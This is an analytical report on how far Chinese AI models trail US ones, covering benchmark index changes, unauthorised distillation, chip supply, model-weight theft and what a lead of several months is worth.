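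The forward-looking figure of eleven months runs from the launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 7 March 2027. scaling01 got the end date by extending the trend of past Chinese scores until it reached 161, an estimate of Mythos Preview's level. That date is less than eight months after K3's release, and the wait could be shorter because K3 was already well above the trend line. At about 14 points a year, the line would have been near 152 in July. scaling01's separate trends for Moonshot and Z.AI reached 161 by the end of December 2026.

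### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the new index

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares independent results for the two models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent works through a computer's command line, the score rose from 13 to 67 per cent in three months. It rose only from 47 to 52 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and from 23 to 25 on the physics test CritPt. The extra post-training evidently made the model much better at carrying out tasks but only slightly better at difficult science.

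K3.1 Pro looked almost level with the frontier for four days. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. It ranked fourth overall, according to Franzen, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a harder version, and the gap between K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed.

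Tests with secret questions or answers carry 60 per cent of the weight in the new index, up from 45 per cent in the old one, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site about China's fall out of the index's top ten. A developer can raise a model's score on a public test by training it on the test's questions, or on many similar tasks, without improving it as much at anything else. The wider gap therefore looks like evidence that Chinese developers had tuned their models to public tests.

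It is some evidence for that, but Artificial Analysis changed the subjects as well. It dropped an office-work test on which K3.1 Pro nearly matched Opus 5.5 and gave more weight to science and realistic programming. The published results show roughly where the 12 points come from:

| Test in the new index | Weight | Opus 5.5, % | K3.1 Pro, % | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 points |
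| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 28 at most | At least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 points |

These four tests account for about 11 of the 12 points. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, contributes the most. K3.1 Pro was much weaker at this kind of work, and secrecy can't explain the gap, because Moonshot had run a version of the test itself and published a score 25 points below Opus 5.5's.

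Scores on HLE-Diamond, a refined, 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, give a stronger hint of tuning. Opus 5.5 scored 61 per cent on the old exam and 68 on the new one, while K3.1 Pro fell from 52 to 37. A model that had learned the old exam's answers, including any wrong ones, would show a similar drop. But half of the new exam tests knowledge, and K3.1 Pro may be weaker on those questions. The CritPt scores give no such hint, since K3.1 Pro scored about three quarters as much as Opus 5.5 on both the public and private versions.

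Tuning to tests probably explains part of the difference between the estimates, and real weakness in science and mathematics explains at least as much. Epoch AI's staff saw something similar when they gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their daily work. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined coding and data analysis, which the best US models handled fairly well.

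*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it. This further complicates comparisons of hacking skill, because a poor result on a test like ExploitBench may reflect that choice rather than the limit of what Moonshot can build.

### Chinese models and open-weight models

Open-weight models and Chinese models only partly overlap, although people often use the open-weight lag as a stand-in for the Chinese one. Meta's Llama models were among the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, when Chinese developers were further behind. This is probably one reason Epoch AI's average lag is shorter for open-weight models than for Chinese ones. By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so the two lags had become similar.

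The gap for Chinese models still differs from the gap for open-weight models, because Chinese companies keep some models closed or release the weights later. When Artificial Analysis launched its new index, it called K3.1 Pro the top open-weight model, although Moonshot had only promised to release the weights by 4 November. The best models available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32 points. That put them 26 points behind Opus 5.5, more than twice K3.1 Pro's gap. The larger gap is more relevant to what criminals can download, and the smaller one to what Chinese companies can build.

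### Size, effort and running cost

Most estimates compare models' best performance and ignore how much hardware they need to run. Artificial Analysis reported in July that Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, against 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 753 billion for GLM-5.2. US companies don't publish the size of their models, but scaling01 thinks Opus 4.8, which K3 beat on many tests, was about half as large as K3. If so, Moonshot needed a much bigger model to get a comparable result. That would matter a lot to a company short of chips, since a larger model generally serves fewer customers on the same hardware.

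The amount of reasoning a model does also affects its score. Opus 5.5 scores 35 points on the new index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro reaches its score by writing at length. It produced 150 million tokens in the older index's tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

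In the first half of 2026, Chinese models were clearly cheaper. UK AISI calculated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro might have been the better choice for a customer with a fixed budget, despite its lag. K3 already cost nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, at $0.94 per task against $1.04 on the Artificial Analysis index. Huxiu reports that by December, Z.AI's GLM-5.4 scored 42 points at $5.08 per task, while GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. Cheaper Chinese models still exist, but at that level of ability the US lead is now larger at equal cost than in the headline scores.

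### Has the lag shrunk since 2023?

The lag shrank between 2023 and mid-2026. The longest lag Epoch AI found was 14 months, about twice any estimate for the summer of 2026. UK AISI, which used similar tests throughout, found that the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. The decline was uneven. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but judged it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, released that August.

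The lag in months has shrunk partly because the frontier began advancing faster. Epoch AI found that its pace almost doubled in April 2024. Gaining seven ECI points took nearly a year before then and about six months afterwards, so a Chinese developer that stayed seven points behind would have cut its lag almost in half. To stay seven points behind, however, Chinese developers had to speed up as much as US ones.

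The same arithmetic makes autumn 2026 look worse for China than it was, at least by the backward-looking measure. Between late October and early December, the top US score on the new Artificial Analysis index rose from 58 to 65 and the top Chinese score from 46 to 47, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18. Huxiu contrasts this with a 4-point gap in January, but that figure comes from the older, easier index. A new US model doesn't change the date on which the US frontier passed the Chinese level, so the backward-looking lag can have grown by at most about six weeks in that time, even if we ignore the one-point Chinese gain. The forward-looking lag grew much more, because Chinese developers now have a larger gap to close.

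The ECI allows a rough estimate for December. Moonshot's scores rose from 148.2 in January to 155.5 in July, a little faster than 14 points a year. If the best Chinese score has kept rising at 14 points a year since K3, it would now be about 161. Mythos Preview reached that level in April and Fable 5 almost reached it in June, so the backward-looking lag would be six to eight months, slightly longer than in July. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave nine months as the possible upper end.

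The forward-looking lag is longer. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend. A Chinese developer at 161 and gaining 14 points a year would need another eleven months to reach that score. K3.1 Pro's progress as an agent suggests that the best Chinese model may already be above 161, which would shorten both lags, but its weak results in science suggest that it may not be.

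## How much of China's progress comes from acquired US technology?

The US government believes that much of China's progress comes from acquired US technology. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy. A Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), cites a US official who said the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

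The public evidence can't settle how much of China's progress comes from acquired US technology, but it limits the plausible range. Unauthorised distillation has probably gained Chinese companies between almost no time and six months.

### Five explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised distillation | Companies that extract more do better than similar ones that extract less, and slow down when they lose access |
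| Open knowledge | Followers everywhere do about equally well for a given amount of computing power |
| Chinese engineering | Chinese companies get more from their chips than other followers do, even where no US model could teach them |
| Computing power bought, rented or smuggled | Progress follows the supply of chips, including chips China isn't supposed to have |
| Ease of following | Any capable follower closes most of a gap quickly and then stays a little behind |

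These explanations overlap. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues that distillation is itself a shortcut to more computing power, because another company's chips produce the training data. Distillation also does little for a developer without good engineers.

Giving each cause a percentage therefore makes little sense. Suppose engineering and distillation each double what a company gets from its chips. Together they quadruple it. If the company lost one of them, it would lose two thirds of its gain, so each would be credited with two thirds and the shares would add up to more than 100%. It is more useful to estimate how many months further behind Chinese companies would be without distillation.

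### Followers outside China

Meta, xAI and France's Mistral could read the same papers as Moonshot and Z.AI, and Meta and xAI had far more chips than the two Chinese companies. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives July 2026 scores, all on one version of its index.

| Developer | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 |
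| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 57 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 54 |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.2 | 51 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 |
| Google, Mistral | – | 50 or lower |

Open knowledge and chips alone can't explain this ranking, or Google, Meta and xAI would all have been ahead of Moonshot. Moonshot's advantage might have come from distillation, better engineering, or an early decision to concentrate on programming and agents, which made up more than half of the index.

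The ranking also changed quickly. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 of the index, the six models it listed at the top were all American, including Meta's newer Muse Spark 1.3, with 48 points. Meta had hired heavily after its Llama 4 models disappointed. A comparison in any one month depends a lot on which companies have just released a model and which are recovering from a bad year.

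Mistral is a better comparison for the Chinese companies because it is also short of computing power. In October, Artificial Analysis called Mistral Large 4 the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. It scored 26 on version 5.0 of the index (Raschka 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*), while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 each scored 32. Mistral faces no chip embargo and has had the same publications to work from, so this gap is the best sign that the Chinese companies have some advantage of their own. The gap doesn't show what that advantage is, but China has more engineers and more companies competing with each other. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, credits China's habit of releasing models openly, which lets developers build on each other's work. By March, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

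Followers outside China also use distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the US start-up Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training its Inkling model. Moonshot's licence allowed this. If K2.5 had learned from Claude, Inkling did so indirectly. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes other prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models. The comparison between Chinese and Western followers is therefore partly one between direct and indirect distillation, and it may understate how much distillation helps.

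### Amounts and dates

Anthropic's counts for May to July 2026 are weak evidence that distillation isn't the main cause of China's progress. If it were, the companies that extracted the most should have the best models. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot, but Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scored 40 on version 4.3 of the index, behind Moonshot's K3 and two models from Z.AI. The evidence is weak because the counts cover only Claude, and some of the exchanges may have come too late to affect these models.

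The counts also suggest that Alibaba wanted Claude's outputs, which contradicts a reasonable argument about who needs distillation. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argued that independent companies depend on it because they lack data, while a company like Alibaba can draw on data from its other businesses.

The timing of the distillation campaigns doesn't settle the question either. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, estimates that the best Chinese model was about 26 ECI points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. US agencies say the campaigns began in late 2024 or earlier, so most of the narrowing came before the known campaigns or just as they started, and the gap then widened. By the report's estimate, the gap was smaller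 again after the campaigns had grown much larger, with Kimi K3 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.

An advocate of either view could use these figures, and there are several reasons not to rely on them:

- The campaigns may have begun before anyone noticed them. Chinese developers could have trained on ChatGPT's answers from late 2022.
- Since o1 appeared in September 2024, reasoning models have advanced by 14 ECI points a year, against 6 for other models, as Epoch AI found. A company that learned to train them would have jumped ahead with or without distillation.
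- January 2025 is when DeepSeek released R1, and OpenAI did not release o3 until April. A gap measured on a follower's release day looks unusually small.
- Chip rules changed too. In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so faster Chinese progress that year could have had another cause.

SCSP likewise concludes that "convergence does not establish causation." It also recognises real Chinese engineering gains, which benchmark scores can't separate from the effects of distillation.

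### Are Chinese models weakest where distillation helps least?

Since distillation passes on reasoning more easily than facts, a heavily distilled model should be good at mathematics and programming but worse at factual recall and unfamiliar work. CNAS sees signs of this pattern in Chinese models, which come closer to US ones on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. But CNAS concedes that developers with few chips might focus on programming anyway because customers pay for it.

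Mistral is a useful check here too, because the US accusations don't concern it. Raschka combines the two science tests in version 5.0 into one score and gives Mistral Large 4 a 13. The same calculation gives about 38 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 60 for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Whole index, as % of Opus 5.5's score | Science, as % of Opus 5.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 79 | 64 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 45 | 22 |

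Both followers do relatively badly in science, and Mistral's drop is steeper. Weakness in science therefore seems to be common among followers and is poor evidence of copying.

Tax work gives a similar result. On *DAYJOB*, a test from Surge AI, which sells training data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 10.8 per cent of attempts to the required standard, Meta's Muse Wonder 6 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.7 5 per cent. The best Chinese result was 1.6 per cent. Kimi K3 scored zero, but so did the French model Mistral Large 4. The American models behind Claude were clearly ahead of the Chinese ones, which suggests that popular indexes make Chinese models look better than they are. The scores are too close to zero to show much about why.

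Gains in factual knowledge are some evidence that Chinese companies are making progress through their own work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly in Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, up from 33 per cent for K2.6 three months earlier. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, and a larger model can hold more of them. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, against 1 trillion for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Moonshot must have used its own computing power to pretrain the larger model, since a pretrained base model can't be bought through an API.

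Chinese models have also outperformed the US models they were supposedly distilled from on some tasks. A White House memo in April said distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1. Distillation alone is unlikely to produce this result, so Z.AI probably added a good deal of its own training.

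### Chips bought, rented and smuggled

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, put the US share of high-end capacity at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. By these estimates, the United States has about five to seven times as much computing power as China, though the gap between individual companies can be larger.

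These shares understate what Chinese companies can use. Some rent American chips through cloud services in third countries, and others have physically carried their training data to data centres in South-East Asia. Chips are also smuggled into China. In February 2026 a senior US official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest, which US rules barred from export to China. Just Security reports the claim without further evidence, and one claim about one model doesn't show how many chips are smuggled.

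Smuggling even a few thousand chips could support a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3. That run needed about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 2,000 chips can supply in 58 days, and newer chips would finish it sooner. But smuggling on that scale would do little to close the overall gap with US companies, which are building data centres with millions of chips.

US officials' claims about smuggling and distillation somewhat weaken each other, because the more hidden chips DeepSeek has, the less distillation is needed to explain its models.

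Catching up with a leading developer has also become easier for everyone. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. A competent team that knows a goal is reachable can therefore follow within months without access to the leader's secrets.

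### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known evidence for Chinese efficiency is the training cost that DeepSeek gave for V3 in December 2024. It is a simple product of chip-hours and an assumed rental price:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek trained the model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with early US export rules. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours, training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000.

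The figure is believable for what it covers. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use:

6 × 37 billion weights × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Spread over the pretraining hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision. Large training runs often reach that fraction. But Willison noted that CNBC could not independently verify DeepSeek's figure or the $4.6 million that an unnamed source gave CNBC for Kimi K2 Thinking.

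The total excludes salaries as well as earlier research and experiments. It uses rental prices, so it also leaves out the large upfront cost of owning a cluster. The figure is for V3, although many accounts, including Just Security's, attribute it to R1. DeepSeek later said the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies' claim that the cost figure is misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data" DeepSeek obtained through distillation. If they mean what DeepSeek would have paid for the data, the omission is probably small, about 5 per cent of the figure for ten million exchanges. They may instead mean what US companies spent on building the teacher models. That cost is real, but developers don't include the cost of other people's work in their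 accounts. US companies, for example, don't count what it cost to write the web pages they train on. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies relied on DeepSeek's own report and did no independent accounting.

The comparisons people make with DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 are more misleading than the figure itself. Wildeford and Bearman cite Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing power for research and development since 2024. That total includes experiments, which DeepSeek's figure leaves out. Even a comparison with GPT-4's final training run needs adjusting, because V3 came out 21 months later. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, V3's developers would have needed only about a seventh as much as GPT-4's to get the same result, even without copying another model's outputs.

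### Essential or merely convenient?

*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models. Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese documents shows that the practice is common. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 of o1's answers, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and made 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. But many of the documents concern smaller, specialised models, and distillation can be common and still have only a modest effect on China's progress.

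CNAS argues that Chinese companies compete fiercely and have invested in elaborate ways to reach US models, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they gained nothing from it. That is probably right, but the gain need not be large. Alibaba's alleged campaign up to June would have cost perhaps $1 million to $4 million, so it only had to be worth more than that plus the legal and political risk.

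CNAS also notes that China has a weak industry for supplying expert-written data and practice environments, so its AI companies may depend on US models for both. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that they could manage without them, because distillation saves time and money but is replaceable. Beren works at Zyphra, a US developer, and says it distils other companies' models because paying human experts is slow and expensive. Beren adds that China has plenty of experts who could write such data if its companies lost access to Claude.

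Beren also argues that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert agrees, and doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in Chinese post-training, but he still takes the volume of distillation seriously. He estimates that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for agent work. His institute's Olmo 3 model used 20 billion for the comparable stage of training.

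The argument from reinforcement learning is strong against the idea that Chinese companies simply copy US models' answers. It is weaker where a US model grades the Chinese model's attempts or writes new tasks, which Beren considers among the hardest parts of reinforcement learning.

### How many months could distillation explain?

Computing power gives a rough way to set an upper limit. If effective computing power at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate, a company with the same methods as the leader but a tenth of its chips should trail by

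ln 10 ÷ ln 15 × 12 ≈ 10 months

Most broad estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. That is two to six months less than the lag of about ten months that Chinese companies' chips would suggest. Distillation explains only part of this difference, because good engineering and uncounted chips also contributed. If the real chip disadvantage is sevenfold, the expected lag falls to less than nine months and the difference shrinks. If US methods reach China half a year late, the difference grows by about two months.

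Epoch AI reaches a compatible result by a different method. It weakly guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold. A threefold reduction would be worth just under five months by the same arithmetic. The evidence for this is thin and mostly concerns small models. Olmo 3, for example, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe.

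The estimate that distillation gains Chinese companies between almost nothing and six months applies to general ability. The lower half of that range is more likely because other causes also help explain those months. The gain could be larger for a single skill that a company targets heavily, such as agentic programming. Even if distillation is worth six months, Chinese companies without it would trail the US by about a year and still be ahead of most of the world.

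An experiment could narrow the range of estimates. Ideally, according to CNAS, it would train a Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. A cheaper version would start from a freely downloadable Chinese base model and repeat only the post-training. US companies could also let independent auditors examine their logs, and could report the volume of distillation in tokens instead of exchanges. Better counts of the chips Chinese companies use would show how much of their progress is left to explain.

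The most direct test would be whether Chinese progress slows after US companies block more distillation. But on 16 November the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, so a slowdown in 2027 would have two possible causes.

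## How quickly does each route erode a lead?

Stolen weights would cut the US lead faster than anything else, but the effect would wear off within months unless the thief could also build a successor. Ideas take longer to have an effect but stay useful for longer. Distillation can't begin until the US company puts a model on sale, so the company controls part of the delay.

### From a US laboratory to a working Chinese model

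A rival has to wait until it can obtain a technology, and then needs more time to produce a working model that uses it (the absorption time).

| Route | When a rival can first reach it | Absorption time | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | When the paper appears, which Google DeepMind delays by six months for some work | Weeks to 8 months | The Allen Institute used GRPO within weeks of R1; DeepSeek V3 used Meta's multi-token prediction after 8 months |
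| Open weights | On release | Days to run; up to 9 months to train a new model on the design | 01.AI released Yi-34B 9 months after the first LLaMA |
| Study of products | On announcement or launch | 10 to 19 weeks | DeepSeek's preview and R1, after o1 |
| Distillation | When customers get access | About 5 weeks at the very fastest, probably a few months as a rule | Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5, though the link is disputed |
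| Insiders and recruitment | As soon as the insider knows it | Perhaps 3 months for a simple idea; much longer for a complex system | Linwei Ding built nothing from Google's files in 19 months |
| Theft of weights | As soon as the weights exist | Probably days to weeks after copying | No known case; the LLaMA leak is the nearest |

Each of these times comes from a single case, and most of the cases are successes. A company that spent a year failing to reproduce o1 would have had no reason to announce it. The table therefore shows how quickly a capable follower can move, but is little help in estimating the speed of an average one.

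The estimate for stolen weights relies on the LLaMA leak of March 2023. About a week after the weights appeared online, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the model on a laptop. But Meta had already published code for running LLaMA, and the model's smallest version was tiny by today's standards. A thief with a closed model's weights would have to write or steal the software that spreads the model over many chips, so a few weeks is a more realistic estimate than a few days for getting it running.

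A developer could collect enough exchanges for distillation in a few days at the rate Anthropic reported for Moonshot, so most of the five weeks would go to cleaning the data, training and testing.

The speed at which insiders erode a lead is the hardest to estimate. A researcher who remembers a one-sentence idea could try it in a new employer's next training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes three months. Linwei Ding had thousands of pages about Google's data centres but no chips and hardly any staff, so his failure is weak evidence of what Alibaba could have done with the same files.

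US companies evidently think that even describing their work would help rivals. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

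### Models that never go on sale

Delaying the release of a finished model delays distillers by the same amount of time, but it doesn't delay hackers who steal the weights. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and starts selling it in May. A distiller who needs two months has some of the model's abilities in July. A hacker who copies the weights in February and needs a month to get them running has all of its abilities in March.

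US companies hold stronger models than they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies, who described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. They did not say how many months ahead the unreleased models are.

The few published clues suggest a smaller difference. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) compared points on a chart from METR's study and found two internal Anthropic models 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date. At Anthropic's recent pace, that is about three weeks of progress. This estimate is one reader's interpretation of a chart, and the models predate Mills's story. Gaps of several months do occur, as when OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it.

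The US lead is therefore larger among models inside the laboratories than among released products. If the best released Chinese model trails the best US product by seven months, and US companies have unreleased models three months ahead of their products, the full gap is ten months. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, which would reduce the gap.

Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models. If the companies did stop, Chinese developers would gradually catch up with the last US models on sale, while the US lead in unreleased models would grow. Distillers could not query those newer models, but hackers and insiders could still try to steal them, and would gain more if they succeeded.

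Keeping a model private doesn't hide its existence either. When an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that used an unreleased version of Claude, rivals learned that such a model was possible. OpenAI's announcement of o1 likewise helped DeepSeek by showing that a model like o1 was possible.

### A lead after a theft

A simple model shows how long a theft might matter. The numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real company.

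Suppose a follower normally trails by six months. It steals weights that are one month old, so its lag falls to one month. It then advances at half the leader's pace, and loses half a month of ground each month until the old lag returns:

months until the old lag returns = (old lag − lag after the theft) ÷ (1 − follower's pace as a share of the leader's)

(6 − 1) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 10 months

The last column of the table counts from the day the thief gets the model running, assuming that takes two months. By then the weights are three months old.

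| Follower's pace after the theft, as a share of the leader's | Months until the old lag returns | The same, with two months to absorb the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 6.7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | Never returns | Never returns |

The follower's pace after the theft affects the lag far more than the age of the stolen weights does. A pace of zero means the thief uses the stolen model but learns nothing from it. Its engineers keep developing their own models, which reach the stolen model's level after five months, and the theft then stops affecting the lag. A thief who could match the leader's pace after the theft would stay one month behind permanently.

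A follower with a steady six-month lag was already advancing as fast as the leader, partly because it could see which of the leader's products had worked and copy those. Once it is only a month behind, it has much less to copy and has to find more of the next steps itself, so assuming that it then moves at half the leader's pace is less pessimistic than it may seem.

Repeated thefts could keep the lag from growing beyond six months. If the thief progresses at half the leader's pace, the lag grows steadily from one month to six over ten months, averaging three and a half. Stealing again every ten months would maintain that average indefinitely. Finding out how the thief got in is therefore valuable even after the weights have been stolen, because it could help prevent the next theft.

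### What stolen weights leave out

A thief who steals a model's weights gets the result of training but no usable record of how it was done. The weights don't come with the training data, practice environments, settings or failed experiments. The thief can inspect the architecture and train the model further, but can't rerun the original process to produce a better model.

A stolen model is an excellent teacher for training other models, because the thief can see the raw reasoning and token probabilities that an API hides. But the stolen model's ability would still roughly limit any model trained this way, and the US company would meanwhile move on to its next model.

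For that reason, the training recipe may be more valuable to steal in the long run. It is also easier to steal because it is much smaller. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect that if US companies soon train an AI that can replace their human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and "maybe even the model weights".

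Stealing a model also doesn't provide the chips needed to run it. A spy agency trying to break into a few networks can do a lot with a handful of copies of a model, but a company trying to automate its research needs a great many. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies apply 10,000 times more computing power to their own models than ordinary users do. If that is even roughly right, a thief with few chips would get much less out of the same model than the company that built it.

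### What a month is worth

METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it put the best public models at up to 27 hours on its mostly software tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The advantage that a lead of m months gives is then

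2^(m ÷ 3.6)

A one-month lead means the leader's model can complete tasks 21 per cent longer than the follower's can at the same success rate. Over five months the gap grows to a factor of about 2.6, so when the leader's model completes 27-hour tasks half the time, the follower's would complete tasks of about 10 hours at that rate.

A five-month lag used to correspond to a smaller difference in ability. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 196 days over its whole record. At those rates, a five-month lag shortens the horizon by a factor of 2.2 or 1.7, respectively. The difference in ability would therefore have grown even if a Chinese company had stayed exactly five months behind.

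The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. With that margin, a model five months ahead would have a time horizon 2.4 to 2.9 times as long. The horizons were much less certain, but an error that changes every model's horizon by the same proportion doesn't affect the ratio between two of them.

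Equal percentage increases in time horizon don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so this flaw matters less for today's models.

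A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on such tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected time horizon for 1 September was 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the projections. If Naam is right, a five-month lag makes less difference in everyday research than a factor of 2.6 suggests.

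How much the lead matters also depends on the job. A customer whose tasks take an hour may barely notice whether a model's horizon is 10 hours or 27, and may prefer the cheaper model. The lead matters most for work that only the stronger model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead of a few months could be decisive. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he considered it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. A company could then run a huge number of copies and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, so an initial lead of a few months might become enormous. But a country that stole the weights of an automated researcher then could begin the same process, even if it had been far behind.

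In the shorter term, Aschenbrenner worried more about ideas than weights. He expected US laboratories to develop the main methods for human-level AI within one or two years, and he expected those methods to leak promptly to China. He also thought growing secrecy would make it much harder for open models to compete.

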